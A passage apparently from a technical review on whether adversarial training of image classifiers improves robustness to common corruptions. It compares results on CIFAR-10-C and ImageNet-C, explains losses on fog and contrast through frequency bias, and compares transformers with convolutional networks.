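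The second sweep includes all 19 corruptions, so it allows an independent check. On the four tuning corruptions, the ResNet-18 averages 84.6% at 1/255, 84.8% at 2/255 and 84.3% at 3/255. Tuning on those four alone would select 2/255, which is also the best radius on the other 15.

A gain of eight points is too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few runs. In the second sweep, every radius from 1/255 to 4/255 is within two points of the best, so a slightly wrong choice would have made little difference. The objection is stronger on ImageNet-100, where the whole gain is under a point.

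The four tuning corruptions are also limited because each resembles some of the test corruptions. The best radius depends on the mix of corruptions. For the ResNet-18, it is 3/255 on the three noise types alone and 1/255 on the other twelve corruptions. A classifier used mostly on foggy images would need a different radius from one used mostly on images with sensor noise, and neither benchmark average would show this difference.

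### Confidence on corrupted images

A user may want to use a network's stated confidence in each answer to decide which answers to distrust. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between that confidence and the network's actual accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. If a network is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 75% of them, its error on that group is 15 points.

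On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ adversarial training reduced calibration error from 16.6% to 10.5%. The improvement probably comes from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If both networks are overconfident at every confidence level, as is common on corrupted images, then average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, which is about 91% for the ordinary network and 94% for the adversarially trained one.

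Calibration got worse on clean images. For a system that receives mainly clean images, the lower error on CIFAR-10-C is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its confidence is.

### A much smaller gain on larger photographs

On ImageNet-100, corruption accuracy was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with the best $\ell_\infty$ radius and 48.4% with the best $\ell_2$ radius. The ordinary network misclassified more than half of the corrupted images, so there was plenty of room to improve, but $\ell_2$ training removed less than 2% of these errors, compared with 35% on CIFAR-10.

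Even these small gains are uncertain. The validation set for the hundred categories has only 5,000 photographs, and Kireev and colleagues did not repeat these training runs with different random seeds. The 0.2-point gain for $\ell_\infty$ could easily be due to chance. The 0.9-point gain for $\ell_2$ is more likely to be real, but confirming it would take several runs.

The drop has several plausible explanations. ImageNet pictures are much larger than CIFAR-10's, and the objects in them cover many more pixels, so sensitivity to single pixels may cause a smaller share of the errors. ImageNet also has fewer training images per category, roughly 1,300 compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000, which may make it harder to learn features that withstand perturbation without losing clean accuracy. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, as it did for Rusak and colleagues' AlexNet, which gained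 on noise and lost slightly on the other corruptions. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 changes all of these conditions at once, so it cannot show which matters most.

Still, the gain on ImageNet-100 was under a point, whereas Rusak and colleagues' ResNets lost ten points on full ImageNet. The difference suggests that much of that loss came from large perturbation radii, although ImageNet-100 has a tenth of the categories and the networks differ.

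Other results on full ImageNet agree. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reports 31.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3 and 23.8% for one trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, both below ordinary networks. On images of this size, the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits changes with an $\ell_2$ norm up to four times as large, so the network trained against the stronger adversary did worse. Part of the accuracy loss comes from the stored averages that batch normalisation uses. Recomputing them on the corrupted images raised the two accuracies to 46.9% and 38.1%, though this requires multiple images with the same corruption at test time.

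Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, adapted the radius to each training image. With one fixed radius, their ImageNet ResNet-50 had only 51.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 95.5%, far worse than the mCE of 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for an ordinary ResNet-50. Adaptive radii raised clean accuracy by more than ten points on three sizes of ResNet and also improved the corruption results. This supports the idea that a uniformly large radius does harm, but it doesn't show whether any radius would beat ordinary training on full ImageNet.

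A sweep like the one on CIFAR-10 could settle that, and suitable networks are public. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes a series of ImageNet ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained with the same 90-epoch recipe at $\ell_2$ radii from 0.25 to 5 and $\ell_\infty$ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255, along with ordinary networks for comparison. Some studies still use a single large radius. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tunes a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.03, about 8/255, and tests it on ImageNet-C. A poor score at that radius would be weak evidence of how training at 1/255 affects robustness to corruptions.

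## Which corruptions become easier, which become harder, and why?

Adversarial training raises accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others, which can't be seen from average accuracy alone. On CIFAR-10, it helps most with noise, frosted-glass blur and pixelation. Fog and low contrast become harder on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when the perturbation radius is small enough that average accuracy across corruptions rises.

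### Results for individual corruptions

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained at their best $\ell_2$ radius, 0.1. The ImageNet figures come from the two ResNets that Rusak and colleagues tested. The developers of those ResNets probably used much larger radii. Each cell gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-152 |
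|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% → 83.4% | 29.3% → 20.5% | 35.7% → 35.2% |
| Shot noise | 60.1% → 86.4% | 27.0% → 19.1% | 34.3% → 34.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 12.4% | 29.6% → 24.8% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% → 87.1% | 38.7% → 21.4% | 45.1% → 22.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.6% → 77.2% | 26.8% → 30.8% | 32.8% → 31.7% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% → 82.3% | 38.7% → 30.4% | 48.4% → 30.9% |
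| Zoom blur | 79.7% → 86.0% | 36.2% → 31.4% | 40.5% → 32.0% |
| Snow | 82.8% → 86.6% | 32.5% → 24.4% | 38.7% → 42.0% |
| Frost | 80.6% → 86.9% | 38.1% → 25.6% | 43.9% → 40.4% |
| Fog | 88.5% → 77.5% | 45.8% → 5.8% | 49.1% → 4.6% |
| Brightness | 93.3% → 92.0% | 68.0% → 51.1% | 71.2% → 58.8% |
| Contrast | 76.4% → 63.5% | 39.1% → 7.8% | 42.8% → 9.3% |
| Elastic | 84.4% → 86.9% | 45.2% → 45.4% | 51.1% → 47.2% |
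| Pixelation | 76.7% → 89.9% | 44.8% → 53.4% | 50.5% → 54.1% |
| JPEG | 79.3% → 90.2% | 53.4% → 56.3% | 60.5% → 58.0% |

On ImageNet, fog and contrast account for about half of each ResNet's total loss. Lower clean accuracy can't explain losses this large. If the ResNet-50's accuracy on fog had fallen in proportion to its clean accuracy, it would be about 37%, not 5.8%. The AlexNet with universal adversarial training also gained 14 points on pixelation, but its accuracy fell from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast.

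A smaller radius reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. The next table averages the CIFAR-10 results of Kireev and colleagues by group and shows fog and contrast separately.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | Fog alone | Contrast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 52.9% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.05 | 74.7% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 65.9% |
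| 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 61.5% | 50.5% |

Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training improves accuracy on every group of corruptions. Their results support this at a radius of 0.05, where gains on snow and frost outweigh the loss on fog. But at 0.1, the radius with the best overall average, accuracy on the weather group is half a point lower than with ordinary training. Even the smallest radius they tried, 0.01, lowered accuracy on fog to 86.7% and on contrast to 72.3%. Accuracy on impulse noise, however, was highest at a radius of 0.5.

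The damage also depends on severity. Ford and colleagues list accuracies at each severity level for Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At the lowest level, the adversarially trained network is eight points behind the ordinary one on both fog and contrast, the same as its deficit on clean images. At the highest, it is 32 points behind on fog (44.2% against 76.6%) and 30 points behind on contrast (55.3% against 85.7%). Averaged over all corruptions, however, the gain that Kireev and colleagues found grows with severity, from 3.5 points at the lowest level to 13.9 at the highest.

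The loss on contrast is harder to estimate than the loss on fog, because ordinary networks' contrast scores vary so much. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report almost the same scores as Ford and colleagues for the adversarially trained network, including 77.0% on contrast. But their ordinary wide ResNet scores 82.3% on contrast, while the one in the earlier study scores 92.2%, so the loss is five points in their comparison and 15 in the earlier one. On fog, the loss is between 17 and 18 points in both comparisons.

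The same results can make adversarial training look better or worse overall, depending on the metric. Yin and colleagues also calculate mCE on CIFAR-10-C, using their ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Adversarial training raises average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsens mCE from 100% to 108%. The error rate on fog rises from 10.0% to 27.4%, which multiplies that term of the mCE by 2.7, while halving the errors on shot noise removes only about half of one term.

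### Distance to the boundary and random noise

Ford and colleagues' geometric argument explains why noise, of all corruptions, should become easier. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image and lies at distance $d$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ moves the image in every direction at once, but sideways movement never crosses a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary counts. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the image has. The network errs when this number exceeds $d$, so

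$$\text{error rate} = P(sZ > d) = \Phi(-d/s),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that it falls below $t$.

When Gaussian noise has standard deviation $s = 0.1$, a decision boundary at distance 0.1 from the image gives an error rate of $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. If adversarial training moves the boundary to 0.2, the error rate falls to $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. A small gain in worst-case distance can therefore remove most of the errors caused by noise.

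The formula also shows how a network can classify most heavily noised images correctly and still fail under a tiny attack. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $s = 0.1$ has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 39. Suppose the network misclassifies only 1% of these noisy copies. Solving $\Phi(-d/0.1) = 0.01$ gives a boundary 0.23 from the clean image, and a typical noisy copy is nearly 170 times as far away.

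Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied, so part of the distance it had gained in the worst direction did not help against random noise.

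When the decision boundary is curved, the distance to the nearest error may not predict the error rate under noise. Suppose a network answers correctly everywhere within 0.2 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrongly everywhere outside that ball. The nearest error is at 0.2, as in the flat example, but noise with $s = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.5. Every noisy copy therefore lands outside the ball, and the error rate is 100% instead of 2.3%. In the opposite case, a thin spike of errors comes very close to the image, and an attacker finds it even though random noise almost never hits it.

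One version of the argument holds for boundaries of any shape, but it concerns attacks on images that are already noisy. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. At $s = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, that distance is again 0.23. So if the typical noisy copy is farther than 0.23 from any error, the network must misclassify less than 1% of the copies. Adversarial training searches for errors around clean images, so it doesn't ensure that noisy copies are this far from an error.

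The ImageNet results show that the gap matters in practice. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50s with $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.12.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.1% | 29.3% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 20.5% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 49.0% | 58% |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust to the attack but the least accurate in noise. Its lower clean accuracy explains part of its poor accuracy in noise, and the compression in the released ImageNet-C files may contribute. Still, a greater distance to the nearest error did not produce better accuracy in noise, although the flat-boundary formula predicts that it would.

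There is no reason to expect the formula to hold for corruptions other than noise. A loss of contrast changes all the pixels in a coordinated way, so a much larger share of the change can point in a single direction than with noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the most severe contrast change has an average length of 9.5. If 5% of that length pointed towards the boundary, the image would move almost 0.5 in that direction, which is farther than training at a radius of 0.1 covers.

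A corruption that changes an image more doesn't always make it harder to classify, or make adversarial training more harmful. At the highest severity, brightening changes a CIFAR-10 image more than fog does (a length of 13.0 against 10.2). Yet the ordinary ResNet-18 is more accurate on brightened images than on foggy ones, and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by only 1.3 points on brightened images, against 11 on foggy ones.

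### Worst-case training and training on noise

Training on noisy images seems a more direct way to improve accuracy in noise, and it can score higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C when only some of the images are noisy. Kireev and colleagues got 85.0% with the ResNet-18 when they added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch, against 83.4% with the $\ell_2$ adversary. When they added noise to every image, which is a common form of the method, the score was 80.5%.

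Their explanation starts from the geometry of noise in many dimensions. Noise of standard deviation $s$ on $n$ pixel values almost always has a length close to $s\sqrt{n}$. For $s = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10, that is 2.77, with very little variation. The noisy copies therefore lie near the surface of a sphere around the clean image, and the network trains on almost nothing from the interior. The two methods minimise different quantities:

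$$\text{noise: } \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2 \approx s\sqrt{n}}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \text{adversarial: } \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

If the maximum loss over a ball is low, the loss is low at every point in the ball, including the clean image at its centre, but a low average loss near the surface of a sphere does not guarantee that the loss is low inside it.

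To test this, Kireev and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images as they raised the noise from zero to 0.1. The network trained entirely on noise of 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that level, and higher loss on both noisier and cleaner images. They call this σ-overfitting, because the network has fitted one noise strength. Neither the adversarially trained network nor the one trained with noise on half its images showed the problem. The half-noise network was also slightly more accurate on clean images, with 93.2% against 92.5%.

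Leaving half the images clean helped most on blur, where average accuracy rose from 75.7% to 83.3%. This fits the explanation, since a blurred image has little pixel-level noise and so differs greatly from the noisy training images. The problem was worse on ImageNet-100, where training with noise on every image gave at best 46.7% corruption accuracy, below the 47.5% from ordinary training. That best result came from the smallest of the ten noise levels tried, 0.001. Adding noise to only half the images raised corruption accuracy to 55.2% but didn't fully eliminate the overfitting, since the network's loss was still higher at a noise level of 0.2 than at 0.45.

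Adversarial training may avoid overfitting mainly because its perturbations are small, an explanation Kireev and colleagues suggest themselves. An adversarial image at a radius of 0.1 is almost identical to the clean one, while a noisy copy at 2.77 is about 28 times as far from it. The contrast between a ball and a sphere is a less likely reason, because the single-step attack in these experiments also puts each perturbation at the edge of the allowed ball. The network is therefore trained on no more of the interior than a noise-trained one is.

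Once noise training avoids overfitting, it closely resembles adversarial training on the other corruptions. Over the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, the half-noise network averages 83.9% and the adversarially trained one 83.8%. Both lose one or two points on brightness, and their largest losses by far are on fog and contrast:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 76.4% |
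| Gaussian noise on half the images | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 83.1% | 68.1% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 77.5% | 63.5% |

When the radius is very small, adversarial training approximates training with the gradient penalty. Applying the penalty directly raised overall corruption accuracy from 74.6% to 78.3%, less than half of the gain from adversarial training, so the approximation leaves much of the benefit unexplained. The penalty still lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. The worst-case search can't be the cause of these losses, since two methods without it also produce them. All three methods make the network less sensitive to small changes in pixel values.

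### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues explain the split between noise and fog by frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the picture and carry its broad shapes and shading. High-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels and carry fine texture. To find out which waves disturb a network, Yin and colleagues drew what they call a Fourier heat map:

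1. Choose one frequency and direction, and build the matching wave pattern.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed $\ell_2$ length, which was 4 for CIFAR-10.
3. Add it to or subtract it from each colour channel of the test images, at random.
4. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images.
5. Colour one cell of a grid according to that error rate, with low frequencies at the centre, and repeat for every other frequency.

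The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. Random noise filtered to a chosen frequency band gave a similar result. The adversarially trained network did much better on high-frequency noise, but its error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's on noise from the narrowest low-frequency band.

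It makes sense for an adversarially trained network to rely on low frequencies, because photographs have most of their energy there and fine texture is faint. Ordinary networks use the fine texture too. When Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving detail that people can hardly see, a network trained on the filtered images still reached about 50% accuracy.

An adversary limited to small perturbations can destroy this kind of information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two dog breeds differ by a fur texture of length 0.05 and an outline of length 2. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can erase the texture or replace it with the other breed's, but can alter the outline by only a twentieth. The texture is therefore unreliable under attack, so adversarial training favours the outline. The attacks change accordingly, and Yin and colleagues found that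 PGD produces perturbations spread over all frequencies against the ordinary network but mostly low-frequency ones against the adversarially trained network.

Corruptions also differ in the frequencies they affect. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many blurs remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter broad shading, which adversarially trained networks depend on more. Yin and colleagues measured the share of each corruption's energy at high frequencies and compared it with the change in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training tended to improve accuracy on corruptions with a high share and reduce it on those with a low share.

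That correlation could have another cause, so their filter experiments are more persuasive. They placed a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of an otherwise ordinary network. If reliance on low frequencies explains the effects of adversarial training, the filter should produce the same effects without adversarial training. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training. The last column uses the ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues.

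| | CIFAR-10, filter | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, filter | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | −3.9 | −9.0 | −5.4 | −14.7 |
| Shot noise | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.0 | −7.9 |
| Frosted-glass blur | +30.9 | +23.4 | +18.1 | +4.0 |
| Defocus blur | +6.1 | −1.0 | +7.8 | −17.3 |
| Pixelation | +18.4 | +12.1 | +9.6 | +8.6 |
| Brightness | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.6 | −16.9 |
| Fog | −8.1 | −17.3 | −16.8 | −40.0 |
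| Contrast | −13.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | −31.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the filter reproduces the pattern well. On ImageNet, the opposite filter, which weakens low frequencies, raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, which supports the explanation.

Reliance on low frequencies does not fully explain the ImageNet results. A network that relies on low frequencies should cope well with defocus blur, which leaves them largely intact. The filtered network does, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 17 points, more than it loses on clean images. It also loses points on noise, where the filter helps. The two ImageNet columns come from different studies, and only the adversarial one uses the compressed image files, but these differences are unlikely to reverse the 25-point gap on defocus blur.

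Brightness also fits the frequency account poorly. Brightening an image evenly is about as low-frequency as a change can be, so the account predicts a loss of accuracy like the one on fog. On both datasets, adversarial training instead lowers accuracy on brightened images about as much as on clean ones.

Yin and colleagues predicted that training a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, would make it more robust to fog. The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the fog corruption fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with fairly little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs.

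Signal strength may explain these exceptions better than frequency. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average, which shrinks fine and broad patterns by the same factor. If a pattern of length 1 shrinks to length 0.1, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 could add or erase it, and adversarial training discourages a network from relying on anything that weak. Fog also weakens the patterns beneath it, while brightening an image evenly leaves most of them at full strength. Training on fog noise would do harm because it makes the network ignore faint broad patterns, which are what remain visible in fog. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why training with Gaussian noise or a gradient penalty does the most harm on fog and contrast.

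### Frequency bias in other networks

The heat maps of adversarially trained networks cover only one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10. The 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers 55 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and transformers. It found a lower frequency bias in adversarially trained models than in normally trained ones, which suggests that adversarially trained models rely more on low-frequency features or on shape.

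Architecture may affect this bias as well. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measure it by taking the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network, and applying a Fourier transform to it. This measures the response to very small changes, whereas the heat map is made by adding large waves to the image. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Adding a penalty that shifts this sensitivity during training improved accuracy on robustness tests, so the bias is at least partly adjustable.

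Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation for transformers' resistance to attacks. Swin did best of the architectures they trained adversarially, and they credit its attention and layered design, which let training concentrate on global features. Features that span much of an image tend to be low-frequency, so if the frequency account is right, an adversarially trained Swin could be very robust to attacks and still do badly on foggy images.

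## Are transformers more robust to corruptions before any adversarial training?

Without adversarial training, transformers do better on ImageNet-C than ResNets of similar clean accuracy if they are trained with enough augmentation and regularisation. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, does about as well as the best transformers of its size, or better. The training recipe matters so much that two studies meant as fair comparisons ranked the two families in opposite orders.

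Ordinary training matters here because the measured effect of adversarial training depends on the ordinary baseline, as the conflicting results on CIFAR-10 showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ResNet and a ViT both classify 45% of corrupted images correctly after adversarial training. If they scored 42% and 30% after ordinary training, the ViT seems to gain five times as much. But a better ordinary recipe might have brought the ViT to 42% as well, and the apparent effect of architecture would then vanish without any change to the adversarially trained networks. Unequal ordinary recipes can also hide a real difference, if the network that benefits more from adversarial training had the better one.

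### Comparisons of ready-made networks

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViT with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of enlarged ResNets. Both had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. A large ViT had an mCE of 45.5%, against 58.3% for a BiT network with somewhat more parameters. Their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 85.2% and 84.7%. The training recipes still differed, since ViT's used the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training, while BiT's used plain gradient descent with momentum and no dropout.

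Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also found an advantage for transformers. ViT-B/16, a mid-sized ViT with patches 16 pixels wide, classified 58.9% of ImageNet-C correctly, compared with 52.0% for a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy (81%). But the ViT has more than three times as many parameters, and the ResNet was pre-trained on a larger dataset, about a billion images labelled by hashtag. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture when comparing public models.

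Transformers' advantage varies by corruption. Benz and colleagues found that ViT's lead was larger on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise. Paul and Chen tested 19 corruptions at the highest severity, and ViT did worse than BiT only on contrast.

The ViTs' weakness on contrast resembles that of adversarially trained convolutional networks, and reliance on low frequencies may partly explain it here too. When Benz and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test images, the ResNets lost accuracy faster than the ViTs, but when they removed low frequencies, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. So ViTs seem to rely on low frequencies even without adversarial training. The resemblance is only partial, since adversarial training helped the CIFAR-10 networks most on noise.

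### Two shared recipes with opposite results

Two research groups tried to make the comparison fairer by training both families themselves. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs with only cropping, mirroring and colour changes as augmentation. The five best on ImageNet-C were all convolutional. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT of about the same size, and found the transformer much more robust.

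The table's first three rows come from Tang and colleagues and the other four from Bai and colleagues. Both groups label their scores as mCE or 1 minus mCE, but the figures are very probably plain averages, and the table treats them as such. Bai and colleagues report an "mCE" of 57.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, far below the usual 76.7%. If 57.9% is a plain error rate, the model's corruption accuracy is 42.1%, close to the 39.2% that Benz and colleagues measured.

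| Network | Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain augmentation | 76.3% | 41.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain augmentation | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Recipe designed for transformers | 75.1% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet recipe | 76.9% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Best recipe found | 75.7% | 47.7% |
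| DeiT-S | DeiT-S recipe | 76.8% | 52.0% |

The two groups' plain ResNet-50s score within a point of each other, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the transformers. With plain augmentation, ViT-B/16 is ten points behind ResNet-50 even on clean images. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, and they overfit easily without strong augmentation. Tang and colleagues' result therefore shows the effect of giving a ViT too little regularisation, and is weak evidence about what the architecture can do. With a recipe designed for transformers, their ViT-B/16 matches the plainly trained ResNet-50. That ViT-B/16 is still ten points behind DeiT-S on corrupted images, and its slightly lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

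Bai and colleagues searched for a recipe that would let ResNet-50 catch up. They changed one part at a time:

1. A smoother decline in the learning rate raised corruption accuracy by one point.
2. Switching to AdamW, the optimiser used for DeiT-S, lowered it by 2.4 points, so they went back to gradient descent with momentum.
3. Adding RandAugment and Mixup raised it by another 4.6 points. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as shearing or contrast changes, and Mixup blends two images and their labels.

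They conclude that the recipe is not the key to the gap, but a better recipe closed more than half of it. DeiT-S led by 9.9 points when each network had its usual recipe and by 4.3 points after this search. The search covered only parts of the DeiT-S recipe, so a wider one might have closed more of the gap.

DeiT's lead over ResNet was smaller after longer training. After 300 epochs with the full DeiT recipe, DeiT-S classified 57.2% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 54.2% for a ResNet-101 that had almost the same clean accuracy and was twice the size. A larger pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-200, scored 62.0% and 59.2%. The best estimate from these experiments is probably that DeiT's design gives it an advantage of about three points over ResNet at equal clean accuracy.

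The same training recipe can suit one family much better than the other, so using it for both doesn't make a comparison neutral. AdamW made ResNet-50 worse, but transformers often fail to train without it. Tang and colleagues found that dropout alone raised ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 40.5% on ImageNet-C, while its effect on convolutional networks was unclear. They also found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped ViT-B/16 far more than ResNet-50, so even the matched data in Paul and Chen's comparison may have favoured the transformer.

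### One transformer with several recipes

The effect of the training recipe is easiest to see when the architecture stays the same. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, report true mCE scores for ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, before they add any adversarial images.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.8% | 74.1% |
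| CutMix | 75.5% | 64.1% |
| Mixup | 77.8% | 61.8% |
| RandAugment with dropout and stochastic depth | 79.9% | 52.5% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on larger images | 81.4% | 58.2% |

CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and stochastic depth skips random layers during training. The best of these recipes lowers mCE by almost 22 points, more than the 13-point gap between ViT and BiT in Paul and Chen's comparison. ViT-B/16 is barely better than the standard ResNet-50 (76.7% mCE) with plain training, but 24 points better with strong regularisation.

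Higher clean accuracy explains only part of this improvement. Benz and colleagues report both mCE and corruption accuracy for their networks, so we can roughly convert one to the other. By that estimate, the best recipe raised corruption accuracy from about 42% to 58%. If corruption accuracy had risen only in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have reached about 46%.

Some of the remaining gain may come from augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. RandAugment can change an image's contrast, which is similar to one of those corruptions. A ResNet trained without RandAugment doesn't see these altered images, which is a difference in training rather than architecture.

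The last row of the table shows that a network can become more accurate on clean images but less robust to corruptions. Fine-tuning on images 384 pixels wide instead of 224 raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but made mCE almost six points worse. This may be because the released ImageNet-C images are only 224 pixels wide, and enlarging them for this network spreads out the noise and blur. Herrmann and colleagues don't test this explanation.

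These differences are large enough to distort a study of adversarial training. If adversarial training improved on a plainly trained ViT-B/16 by five points, that would be less than half the gain Tang and colleagues got from dropout alone on the same architecture.

### Attention and other design features

Bai and colleagues attribute the transformers' remaining lead to their self-attention-based architecture. They tested this partly through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the category probabilities of a teacher network. With DeiT-S as its teacher, a ResNet-50 reached 45.8% on corrupted images, compared with 44.4% under the same recipe without a teacher. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 reached 50.7%, above its teacher's 44.4%. The robustness therefore seems to depend on the student's design rather than on its teacher. But DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in much more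 than attention, including how they divide up the image and normalise their signals, so the experiment can't show which feature is responsible.

Benz and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches as ViT does but mixes information between them with ordinary fully connected layers instead of attention or sliding filters. Its mid-sized version classified 47.0% of corrupted images correctly, against 39.2% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy. The larger version scored 40.5%, slightly above that ResNet-50, even though it was four points less accurate on clean images. The training recipes differed, but these results show that a network without attention can beat a standard ResNet on corruptions.

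The convolutional network ConvNeXt provides stronger evidence. The table gives mCE for ordinarily trained networks in the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with clean accuracy in brackets. None of these networks was pre-trained on a larger dataset. XCiT is a transformer whose attention relates feature channels, rather than patches, to each other.

| Parameters | ConvNeXt | Swin | XCiT | ViT |
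|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–48 million | 49.5% (83.2%) | 54.9% (83.2%) | 49.9% (82.4%) | not tested |
| 80–84 million | 46.8% (83.8%) | 54.4% (83.4%) | 49.5% (82.6%) | 65.7% (75.8%) |
| 180 million or more | 44.6% (84.3%) | not tested | 49.8% (83.0%) | 64.6% (75.2%) |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, matches XCiT at the smallest size and is more robust than every transformer at the two larger sizes. T2T-24, a transformer of intermediate size, has a slightly lower mCE (48.0%) than the smallest ConvNeXt, but it has 61 million parameters to ConvNeXt's 48 million. The small Swin and ConvNeXt are the most closely matched pair, with almost the same size and identical clean accuracy, and ConvNeXt's mCE is more than five points lower.

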